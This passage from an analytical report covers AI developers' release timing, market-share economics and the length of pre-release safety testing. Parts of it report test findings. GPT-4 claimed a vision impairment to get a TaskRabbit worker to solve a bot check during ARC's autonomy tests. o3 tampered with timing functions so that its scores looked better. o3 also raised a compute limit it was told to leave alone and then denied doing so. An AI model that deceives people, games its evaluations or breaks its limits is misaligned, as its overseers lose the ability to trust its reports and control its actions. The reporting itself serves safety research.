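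The evidence about search revenue is less direct. In a December 2022 New York Times article, Grant and Metz reported that digital advertising had brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue in 2021. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee whose startup was building similar technology, told them that people who get a perfect answer have no reason to click on an advertisement. Five days after ChatGPT's launch, Fortune (2022) wrote that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had little to gain from rushing out products that could damage trust or cannibalize revenue. These sources explain why Google might have wanted to wait, but they do not show that its executives waited for that reason.

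Current and former employees told the Journal that executives saw public demonstrations as a risk to Google's reputation and to its search-advertising business. The risk to the business could be that a chatbot would take searches away (cannibalization), or that an embarrassing chatbot would make people trust Google's search results less.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind and worked at Google while it was developing LaMDA, has been more definite. In *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a 2023 newspaper report, he said that Google had been unwilling to undermine its existing revenue, rather than cautious. He later gave a more mixed account, reported in ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*. He said that about half the people at Google were skeptics, who objected to invented facts and safety problems as well as to the harm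 a chatbot might do to search. Suleyman was competing with Google both times, first at the chatbot company Inflection AI and then as head of Microsoft's AI division.

Google also refused small releases. Giving a few outside researchers access to LaMDA would have displaced almost no searches, but one bad conversation could still have made headlines. Concerns about reputation and accuracy therefore explain the early refusals better than lost advertising does. Lost advertising probably mattered more in deciding whether to offer a chatbot to everyone. In both cases Google was protecting its search business, which depended on advertisements and the public's trust.

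The case fits Christensen's theory at least as well as Arrow's. A chatbot was worse than search at giving accurate answers, which Google's users relied on most, but better at conversation, which was new. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in December 2025 that the company had underinvested in the technology and was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things (Search Engine Land, *Sergey Brin*). The company he describes, unlike Arrow's incumbent, did not take the new product seriously enough.

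### OpenAI's two-week launch

OpenAI spent most of 2022 preparing to release GPT-4. Kevin Roose of The New York Times described how the company changed its plan in a February 2023 column, which Picciano (2023) reprinted in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*. GPT-4 was nearly ready, and OpenAI planned to release it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November 2022, executives told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks instead. They decided to update an unreleased one that ran on an improved version of GPT-3, a model from 2020. ChatGPT came out thirteen days later.

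Three people with knowledge of the company gave Roose two reasons for the change. Some executives worried that rivals might upstage OpenAI by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4. Executives also thought that an early release would give them feedback to help improve the new model.

The feedback proved useful. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and used them in training GPT-4. The launch version of GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on an internal test of avoiding false statements. But fear of a rival's launch, unlike a wish for feedback, explains why the chatbot had to come out within two weeks.

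This is good evidence of preemption, because it shows both the original plan and the reason for changing it. Its main weakness is that the sources were anonymous and OpenAI declined to comment. OpenAI's leaders also may not have expected to win a large market. The night before the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times history excerpted in New Savanna's *Cage match in Valley 2* (2023). Some employees thought a chatbot based on a two-year-old model might seem boring.

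OpenAI, however, had no popular chatbot whose sales ChatGPT could take, so the replacement effect gave it almost no reason to wait. Using an older model also made it easier to launch early. ChatGPT carried no advertisements, and each conversation cost a few cents in computing power, so Google would have been worse off replacing its profitable searches with such conversations. OpenAI began selling a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023, by which time ChatGPT had more than 30 million users.

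Staff had only thirteen days to prepare ChatGPT for public use after OpenAI decided to launch it. The chatbot already existed by then, so the time available to evaluate it was longer. After the launch, outages were frequent and users found ways around some of the safety features.

### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

Anthropic had its own chatbot before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME, also describes the training but says it finished in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Perrigo he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems.

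Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By its own account, it waited until the release would no longer push other developers forward, which is nearly the opposite of preemption. A firm trying to preempt its rivals would release a model while it was still ahead. Anthropic's account is favorable to the company, although it was published while the decision was still recent.

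Anthropic had held back Claude and Google had held back LaMDA, but it is doubtful that this slowed anyone down. OpenAI's executives were still worried about rival chatbots in November 2022. Roose does not identify the rivals they had in mind. If Anthropic was one of them, its decision could have reassured the executives only if they knew about it and expected it to last.

### Google's answer

Google's management declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's launch. According to Grant and Metz, Pichai reorganized the work of many groups, and Google moved people from several departments, including Trust and Safety, to new AI products until its conference the following May. Some of the staff responsible for preventing harm were therefore helping to launch products. According to the New York Times history, worries about safety across Silicon Valley that year "were shunted aside — at least for the moment".

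Google's market position helps explain the alarm. The Economist's *Is Google’s 20-year dominance of search in peril?* reported that Google's share of American search advertising was on course to fall from 67% in 2016 to 54% in 2023, as Amazon and others gained ground. It argued that none of those competitors had threatened Google's existence, but that conversational search might.

Google told one of its AI teams in an internal memo to prioritize a response to ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023). On February 6, 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced Bard, a chatbot running on a lightweight version of LaMDA, and opened it to a small group of testers. The next day, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology. Bard was therefore an answer to ChatGPT, although Google may have chosen the exact date to get ahead of Microsoft. Neuron Makers writes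 that the timing of the two announcements was no accident, but gives no evidence of when Google had planned to announce Bard.

Chatbots still made things up. Both companies' February previews contained factual errors, and Google told the Journal that it had wanted to give Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect. Google had therefore lowered its standard for release after a rival launched. Its earlier reason for holding LaMDA back could have been fear of a scandal over mistakes or a wish to protect search revenue. ChatGPT weakened both reasons, because people had now seen a chatbot make mistakes and were already taking their questions to one.

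Google still kept the chatbot separate from its main product. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* that the executive in charge had described Bard to staff as "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search". Keeping Bard separate from search would have limited how many searches it replaced and how much people relied on its answers. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, the same month as Mollman's report.

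### How long GPT-4 was tested

OpenAI was still testing GPT-4 while ChatGPT was attracting its first users. Willison (2023) recorded the release date with OpenAI's announcement, and Neuron Makers describes the Bing launch. The other dates come from the *GPT-4 Technical Report*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training, and OpenAI begins recruiting outside testers |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT on an older model |
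| February 7, 2023 | Microsoft presents the new Bing, which runs on GPT-4 |
| March 10, 2023 | OpenAI staff try to provoke harmful behavior from the launch version |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |

More than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk and law tested early versions of GPT-4 and versions with unfinished safeguards for OpenAI. In each round of testing, the experts looked for dangerous behavior, and OpenAI then retrained the model or added safeguards. By launch, GPT-4 complied with requests for prohibited content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

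The cybersecurity testers found that GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. With background information about a target, it could draft a convincing phishing email. Another tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemistry literature, modifying molecules and checking whether a supplier sold them. Starting from a harmless leukemia drug, the system found alternative compounds for sale. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the compound arrived at the tester's home. Someone could use the same method to look for substitutes for dangerous chemicals.

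The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, tested whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. It put the model in a program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC tested whether this system could earn money, set up more copies and make itself harder to shut down. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer. Overall, ARC found the model ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources.

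But ARC never had access to the final version, and it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task). The final version could handle longer texts and solve problems better, and OpenAI acknowledged that lacking these abilities had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI also wrote that a reliable judgment would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 without either step. The months of testing gave OpenAI time to fix many problems, but did not settle this question for the version it released.

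Microsoft also made a version of GPT-4 publicly available in Bing 35 days before OpenAI released the model. That left about six months for testing before the first public use, instead of seven. After users reported disturbing conversations with Bing, Microsoft limited the length of chats.

OpenAI says it spent six months on safety work for GPT-4 partly because it feared that competition would lower safety standards. It asked forecasters with good track records how launching GPT-4 might affect the pace of AI development, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI released the model in March 2023 without that extra delay, but it did not bring the release forward, since it had planned to launch in early 2023. Launching ChatGPT on an older model let OpenAI get ahead of its rivals without cutting short the tests of its strongest one, but it also set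 off much of the competition OpenAI said it wanted to avoid.

### What waiting cost

In February 2023, Pichai told Google's employees that some of the company's most successful products had not been first to market but had earned users' trust over time. By October 2025, he was giving OpenAI credit for going first. In NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he compared ChatGPT to YouTube, which appeared while Google was working on video search in 2006. He said Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later, but it was not yet good enough for people to accept from Google. Brin thought Google had made its mistake much earlier, by not investing enough after its researchers published the transformer paper in 2017.

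OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late 2025 that Google could have smashed OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025).

Amodei told Perrigo that holding Claude back was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". Perrigo estimates that the decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In a podcast interview in February 2026, reported by NDTV, Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. He thought the world had gained a few months in return. That is about the most it could have gained, because ChatGPT launched only three months after Claude finished training by Perrigo's account, and six to nine months after by Anthropic's.

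If Amodei is right about the consumer market, a head start of a few months had a lasting effect, which suggests that many early ChatGPT users stayed when alternatives appeared. But OpenAI also had the better model for nearly a year after GPT-4's release, until Anthropic overtook it with Claude 3. Some users may have stayed because GPT-4 was better, not because ChatGPT came first.

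## What takes a model's sales: a marketplace from 2024 to 2026

A developer gives up little by replacing a model whose customers are about to leave anyway. Developers rarely publish sales by model, so it is hard to tell how soon customers leave, or whether they go to a rival or to the developer's own next model. OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells API access to models from almost every major developer, publishes each model's usage. Its buyers can switch models by changing one line of code, and they pay the developer's list price plus a small fee.

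In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Yukun Zhang, Tianyang Zhang and Qiqi Xu rebuilt OpenRouter's weekly sales from 437 archived copies of its rankings page and, for the last 22 weeks, from its data feed. They estimated each version's revenue as its usage times its list price. Their data cover 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They gave each version a single capability score based on Artificial Analysis's benchmark results. One unit of the score is one standard deviation across paid models, and the best available model improved by about one unit a year.

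These buyers differ from AI users as a whole. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes them as mainly app developers, disproportionately young and startup-oriented. About half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies is for programming. Large companies with negotiated contracts buy elsewhere, and the data exclude consumer products such as ChatGPT. The results therefore describe customers who can leave easily, the ones a developer has most reason to worry about when a rival launches a model.

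### How quickly a version loses its share

Zhang and colleagues call a version "frontier" if, at launch, it was among the most capable tenth of versions on sale. They measure its decline from four weeks after launch, because buyers need time to adopt a new model. From that point, the median frontier version loses half of its share of OpenRouter's revenue in 12 weeks and three quarters in 20. After a year, it has about 4% of its starting share left. Demirer and colleagues similarly found that none of the ten most-used models in December 2025 had existed that February.

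How quickly a model loses its share of usage depends on what buyers use it for. In programming, a frontier version's share halves in nine weeks, while in role-play this takes about seven months. In translation, the share does not fall during the first year, perhaps because older models already translate well enough.

In a growing market, a model version can lose share without losing much revenue. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than it had shortly after launch. But OpenRouter grew faster than the developers whose models it resells. If its revenue had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78%, which is probably closer to what developers see in their own accounts.

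Most of the money therefore comes early. Zhang and colleagues divided the reported revenue of closed-model developers among their model versions. They estimated that a typical version's lifetime revenue equals about five months of revenue at the rate it reached four weeks after launch. This supports Dean Ball's argument that labs have only a few months to recover a model's cost, even though they usually keep serving it for much longer.

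Price competition explains almost none of the decline. Buyers leave because they can get a better model for a similar price. Developers of closed models changed a version's list price in fewer than 5% of the months it was on sale. One large exception came on July 30, 2026, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% (Willison, 2026).

### Who gains what an old version loses

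OpenRouter's rankings do not show which model a buyer used before, so Zhang and colleagues inferred which models took sales from which others. They treat a version's share as its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on sale. A version can then lose share either because its appeal falls or because the total rises. To tell these causes apart, they assume that versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices keep a constant appeal.

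Suppose these older versions fall from 10% of the market to 9% in a week when two new models launch. The rival's new model gets 8% of the market and the developer's own gets 2%, so every version with constant appeal loses a tenth of its share. The method attributes four fifths of that loss to the rival's model and one fifth to the developer's own.

For the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, these weekly losses added up to an average fall of 2.41 log points, or 91%, in a version's share of tokens (the units of text in which developers measure usage) between its fourth week and its fifty-second. A fall of *x* log points multiplies a share by e^(−*x*).

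For this calculation, the researchers assumed that a new model takes sales from all existing models in proportion to their shares, whoever made them. They then repeated it assuming that buyers see models from the same developer as closer substitutes.

| Source of the loss | All versions equally close substitutes | A developer's versions closer substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Newer versions from rivals | 84% | 79% |
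| The developer's own newer versions | 14% | 36% |
| Older versions | 2% | 6% |
| Free, small and unmatched models | 6% | 5% |
| The version's own price and appeal | −4% | −25% |
| Weeks without data | −2% | −2% |

In the right-hand column, rivals and successors together account for 115% of the loss. Their share can exceed 100% because, by this calculation, the old version also became more appealing than its developer's other models, which offset part of the decline (the negative 25%). But a version's weights never change, so it has few ways to become more appealing. This is a reason to suspect that the 36% attributed to the developer's newer versions is too high.

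The 84% has a different weakness. It depends heavily on how many of the new models come from other developers. Suppose five developers of equal size each replace their only model, and every customer stays with the same developer. Each old model loses all its sales to its own successor, but the proportional method would still attribute 80% of the loss to rivals, because rivals made four of the five new models.

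The release counts fit this concern. Zhang and colleagues follow four flagship models closely: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. While these were on sale, rivals made 253 releases of comparable or greater capability, and the four developers made 45 of their own. Rivals made about 85% of these releases, almost the same as their estimated share of the lost sales. But each successor seems to reduce the old version's sales more than each rival model does, by an extra 0.22 log points over eight weeks at the same capability gap and market share.

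How much the 84% overstates rivals' role depends on how loyal buyers are to a developer, and the evidence on OpenRouter suggests only moderate loyalty. The researchers estimate loyalty at 0.21 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.39. Across that interval, rivals account for 70 to 86% of the loss and a developer's own successors for 15 to 62%. Data from 277 applications also suggest some loyalty, since older models from the same developer lost somewhat more than others when a new model entered an application. But the difference was barely larger than its standard error, so these data don't settle the question.

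OpenAI's 2026 price cuts also suggest that customers move between developers. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold during discounts from July 27 to August 14. Most of the share Luna and Terra gained came from other labs' models, and use of OpenAI's full-price Sol still rose slightly. Buyers who respond to a discount may be less loyal than those who move to a new flagship.

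Other choices in the method matter less. The 84% estimate falls to 68% if a frontier version has to be in the top tenth of that week's new models, and to 53% if only versions at least a year old count as having constant appeal. Rivals remain the largest source of loss in each case. Because the sample has only 28 versions, the sampling uncertainty around the 84% is wide, from 63 to 112%.

These figures do not apply to consumer apps. When OpenAI makes a new model the default in ChatGPT, the old one immediately loses most of its traffic to its successor, whatever rivals are doing. If the data included such apps, the share of sales that developers take from their own older models would almost certainly be higher.

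### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest case of a model losing its sales to its successor. It earned more than 80% of OpenRouter's revenue in early 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, and within four weeks the older model had lost three quarters of its share, even though its price had not changed.

Demirer and colleagues compared daily usage in the 20 days before and after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of 3.7 rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. The same happened when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced 3.7, although many buyers kept using 3.7. In an earlier preliminary analysis, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Andrey Fradkin described how releases differ in their effects on older models.

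Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, cheap model that was not at the frontier, came out less than three weeks before Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had a very different effect. Total usage on OpenRouter grew roughly in line with use of the new model, and Demirer and colleagues saw little sign that it had taken sales from existing models. A developer can therefore add a cheap model and take far fewer sales from its own older models than a new flagship would.

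GPT-4o declined more gradually. It reached 18% of paid revenue, then lost share in steps as rivals released comparable models one after another. A year after launch, its share was less than 1%.

Claude's large share explains part of the contrast. If new models take sales in proportion to existing shares, about 80% of a new Claude model's sales on OpenRouter would have come from Anthropic's older models, so by Arrow's reasoning Anthropic would have had little to gain there. But OpenRouter was only a small part of Anthropic's market. Across all customers, Anthropic may have expected to win far more business from OpenAI and Google than it did on OpenRouter.

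It is also unclear how many customers Anthropic would have lost by waiting. Rivals released comparable models in the same weeks, so some buyers might soon have left Claude 3.5 Sonnet anyway. Comparing weeks with and without rival launches does not help much, because launches are almost constant. An older version's share falls by an average of 0.26 log points in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, and by 0.24 in the rare four-week periods with no such release nearby.

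### What it costs to stop releasing

If a developer stopped releasing models while its rivals continued, how quickly would it lose its position? Zhang and colleagues answer this with an estimate of how strongly buyers respond to capability. At the same price, a version one unit more capable than another gets about fifteen times its share. A developer that stands still then loses share each year at the rate

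θ × (1 − s) × g,

where θ is buyers' sensitivity to capability (2.74), s is the developer's current share (27% for a leading developer) and g is the yearly improvement of the best models (1.03 units). The result is 2.07 log points a year before the inputs are rounded. At that rate, the developer would lose half its share in four months and about 87% in a year.

The formula works fairly well for single versions. It predicts that a frontier version will lose 2.78 log points of share a year. The division of losses described above, which uses neither θ nor g, gives 2.56. The figure for a whole developer has no similar check.

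If every developer of closed models stopped at the same time, each would still lose share to open-weight models, but at only 0.53 log points a year, which would halve its share in about sixteen months. A developer that alone waited four extra weeks for safety testing could lose up to 15% of its share during that time (2.07 × 4/52 = 0.16 log points). If the other closed developers waited too, it would lose about 4%. In both cases it could win back some of the loss when it released its model.

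The estimate of 0.53 assumes that open-weight models would keep improving at the same pace after closed models had stopped. It may be too high, because few buyers seem to move between the two groups. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), an undergraduate thesis on the same marketplace, estimated that buyers respond to price changes about fifteen times as strongly within each group as across them. But the capability gap between the best closed and open-weight models halved between 2024 and 2026, and another narrowing of that size would raise the loss to 1.09 log points a year.

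A developer that keeps releasing can hold its position much longer than any one version does. When a release moves a developer clearly ahead, its lead over the average of the top five developers shrinks from 0.51 units to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a successful release helps the developer's later versions.

Buyers also take time to switch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the shift caused by a new model happens within five and a half weeks. By the time rivals caught up, a developer with a seven-week lead, about the median on Epoch AI's index, would have gained roughly three fifths of the extra share its lead could bring. The new customers would then leave just as gradually. In this model of switching, slower movement spreads the reward for a head start over more weeks but does not make it much larger.

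### When a new release is worth its cost

Developers improve their models continuously but release them in steps. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a fixed cost F for each release, which covers evaluation, safety work and preparing to serve the model. While the developer's unreleased work improves at a rate g, the version it sells stays the same. Let Δ be the improvement it could release today, and G(Δ) the extra profit per year from releasing it. With its rivals held fixed, the developer should release when

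g × G′(Δ) = r × [G(Δ) − rF],

where r is the rate at which it discounts future profit and G′(Δ) is the extra yearly profit from a slightly larger improvement. The left side is the benefit of waiting, which is that the improvement keeps growing. The right side is the cost of waiting, which is the profit the developer postpones, less what it saves by paying F later.

A very small improvement would win few buyers, so the developer does better to wait. Once the improvement is large enough to attract most of the buyers the developer could win, waiting longer adds little. The developer therefore releases at regular intervals of Δ/g, which are longer when a release costs more.

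This calculation does not depend on rivals' plans. A developer might release every few months only because an improvement takes that long to become worth the cost of releasing it. More expensive safety work would slow releases down, and cheaper automated testing would speed them up, even if competition stayed the same.

However, the model includes the cost of safety work but not the time it takes, so a developer that pays F can release immediately. The model can therefore show how costs affect the number of releases, but not whether a developer shortens an evaluation to launch before a rival.

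### How much speed rivalry adds

To include rivals, Zhang and colleagues simulated a market with two identical firms. Each month, each firm either pays the release cost and brings its model up to the frontier or lets its current model fall another month behind. Its profit depends on its market share, which depends on how far its own model and its rival's are behind the frontier. Buyers can also choose an open-weight model that improves with the frontier.

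The researchers compared this competition with two alternatives. A cartel chooses both firms' releases to maximize their joint profit, so it gains nothing when one firm takes customers from the other. A welfare planner maximizes the firms' profits plus the benefit to buyers.

| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Releases per firm per year, competing | Cartel | Welfare planner |
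|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 |

Competing firms release more often than cartel members, and the difference is the effect of rivalry. At a release cost of 0.6%, each competing firm releases every three months and each cartel member every four, so rivalry raises the number of releases by a third. At 4%, the intervals are about eight and nine months, and rivalry raises the number by about 15%.

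In this model, most releases would happen even if the two firms formed a cartel instead of competing with each other. That is only limited evidence against the idea that developers replace their models mainly to stay ahead of rivals. The cartel would still have to keep up with open-weight models, so the comparison misses any pressure from them to release sooner. Competition could also have a larger effect in a market with more than two firms.

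The row of the table closest to the real market is also uncertain. The researchers chose the range of release costs by comparing the cost of a training run, between $100 million and $1 billion, with developers' revenue. Evaluation and safety work alone would presumably cost less. The main reason to prefer the rows below 1% is that firms in those rows make four to six releases a year, about as many as leading developers do. For costs between 1 and 3%, the simulation reached no stable pattern, because each firm kept changing its plans in response to the other's.

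Where a stable pattern exists, the firms never release in the same month. At costs of 0.4 to 0.8%, each releases one to two months after the other, and the lead changes eight to twelve times a year. They take turns because a firm gains more share by pulling ahead than it loses by falling behind. If three equal developers hold 27% each, one that moves 0.3 units ahead, or about three and a half months of progress, raises its share to 46%, while one that falls 0.3 units behind drops to 14%. Each firm therefore prefers to jump ahead or let its model age rather than stay level, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the race a preemption game.

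The planner releases most often because buyers get more from better models than they pay for. But its calculation leaves out all safety harm, including accidents, misuse and the risks of a shorter safety review, so its 12 releases a year is not a recommended pace.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much harm would change the result. The planner would treat expected harm from each release as an added release cost. At a release cost of 4% of the market's annual revenue, the planner makes 4 releases a year, as many as the competing firms make at 0.6%. An expected harm per release of 3.4% of annual revenue, or $340 million in a market with revenue of $10 billion a year, would therefore bring the planner down to the competing firms' pace. With a larger expected harm, the competing firms could be releasing too often.

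The planner's numbers also depend on how strongly buyers respond to prices, which the data do not establish. The researchers' main estimate implies that a 10% price increase would reduce a version's sales by about 7%. If that were right, a developer could increase its profit by raising its price, so buyers must be more sensitive than that. Lisk got just under 8% and found the underlying problem, which is that individual models' prices hardly ever change. Demirer and colleagues estimated about 11%, but for buyers choosing among companies that host the same open-weight model. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter usage, suggests that buyers may differ widely from the average, since businesses pay high prices for important tasks while hobbyists look for cheap models.

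If buyers are as sensitive as developers' profit margins imply, the planner makes 6 releases a year instead of 12 when the cost is 0.6%, and 3 instead of 4 when it is 4%. An expected harm of less than 3.4% would then slow the planner to the competing firms' pace. The results for the competing firms and the cartel stay the same, because they do not depend on the benefit to buyers.

### Anthropic's one-week lag

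The release dates give a more direct hint about rivalry. Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks Zhang and colleagues examined for this purpose. Developers released 30 frontier versions in that time, 8 of them Anthropic's. The median Anthropic release came one week after a rival's.

The other 22 releases were about 5.3 weeks apart on average (116/22). If Anthropic had chosen its dates at random, the median time since the last rival release would have been about 3.7 weeks (5.3 × ln 2). The actual median was much shorter, which suggests that Anthropic's releases were connected to its rivals'.

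With only 8 releases, the evidence is modest. For the median to be a week or less, at least four of them had to come within a week of a rival's, which has about a 3% probability of happening by chance. But the data are weekly, so a gap of "one week" could be as long as thirteen days. If we count any gap under two weeks, the probability rises to about 22%. Releases can also fall close together for reasons other than competition, such as new hardware reaching several developers at once.

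Even if the connection is real, it looks more like Anthropic responding to rivals than preempting them. Anthropic could not have trained and tested a new model in a week, but it could have had one nearly ready and moved the launch forward. The time from each Anthropic release to the next rival release would be a better test of preemption, but the researchers do not report it.

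## o3 and the time given to testers, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI released o3, then its most capable reasoning model, on April 16, 2025. Five days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that the company now gave staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the testing, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4's testers had about six months and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025).

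The sources blamed competition for the shorter testing schedule. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* lists Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with. One tester called the schedule reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models on specialized data, to see whether someone could adapt them for purposes such as making biological weapons, but had done this only with older, less capable models. Some tests used checkpoints, versions saved before training is finished. A former technical employee called testing checkpoints bad practice because the released model may differ from the tested one.

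OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard requires fine-tuning. Automation could explain part of the cut in testing time, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but it helps less with tests that people have to design, debug and interpret.

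The Financial Times account is good evidence that testers felt rushed, but it does not show that OpenAI was trying to release o3 before a particular rival launched. In February 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. On April 4, ten days after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, he announced that o3 would come out within weeks after all. He said that GPT-5 was harder to put together than expected and that more time would improve it. If competition also played a part, the dates suggest that OpenAI was responding to Google's model, which was already out, more than trying to preempt a rival.

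### What outside testers wrote about o3

METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4, worked on earlier checkpoints of o3 for 15 days, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), or for three weeks by METR's own count. OpenAI also gave access to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to the security firm Pattern Labs, and to the US and UK governments' AI institutes. The card does not say how long their tests lasted, so some may have had only the few days that the Financial Times described.

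METR still considered its testing time short. It used only simple scaffolds (programs that give a model tools and let it work in steps) and expected longer testing to be more thorough, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. TechCrunch later clarified that METR had not meant it had less time than for o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model.

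METR had even less time with two earlier models. It had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. It received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before that model's release in February 2025. The large drop in METR's testing time, from the months given for GPT-4, therefore happened before o3.

Testers did find problems with o3. METR found that the model cheated in roughly 1% of its task attempts. When asked to make a program run faster on a graphics chip, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by replacing the timing functions so that the program appeared faster than it was. In another test, Apollo gave o3 a limit of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised it to 500 and then denied doing so.

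METR noticed no sign that o3 was sandbagging (deliberately hiding what it can do), but could not rule this out from the model's outputs. It thought reliable detection would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning. More testing time alone would not have solved that problem. According to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*, METR also wrote that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough to manage its risks.

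### Documented windows since o3

Developers often name their outside testers without stating how long the testers had. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect the published figures and then spot-checked them. The table combines those figures with information from the o3 card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and a footnote on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

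| Model and release date | Tester | Documented window | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 16, 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Time given to the other testers |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, access from July 10 | Whether access lasted until release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week, access from September 22 | Exact number of days |
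| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo | Less than a week | Exact number of days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 19, 2025 | METR | Two weeks, access from November 4 | Last day of access |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from November 13 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of attacks on safeguards | Exact dates |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Exact dates |
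| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | Exact dates |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | First checkpoint on January 24 | Length of testing |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, April 2 to 9 | Time given to UK AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | Exact dates |

These figures do not show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI had about a week for two Claude models and three working days for the next. There are only a few figures for each tester, and some count days of work while others count the days between first access and release.

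The table also leaves out most of the industry. The only Google model on miclchen's list is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside groups tested for "a number of weeks" in early 2024, and the list has no models from xAI or the Chinese developers.

Most of the testing periods are still much shorter than the 20 business days deemed appropriate for most serious risks under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR's access to GPT-5 comes closest, starting 20 business days before the release. Anthropic described UK AISI's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as done at fairly short notice.

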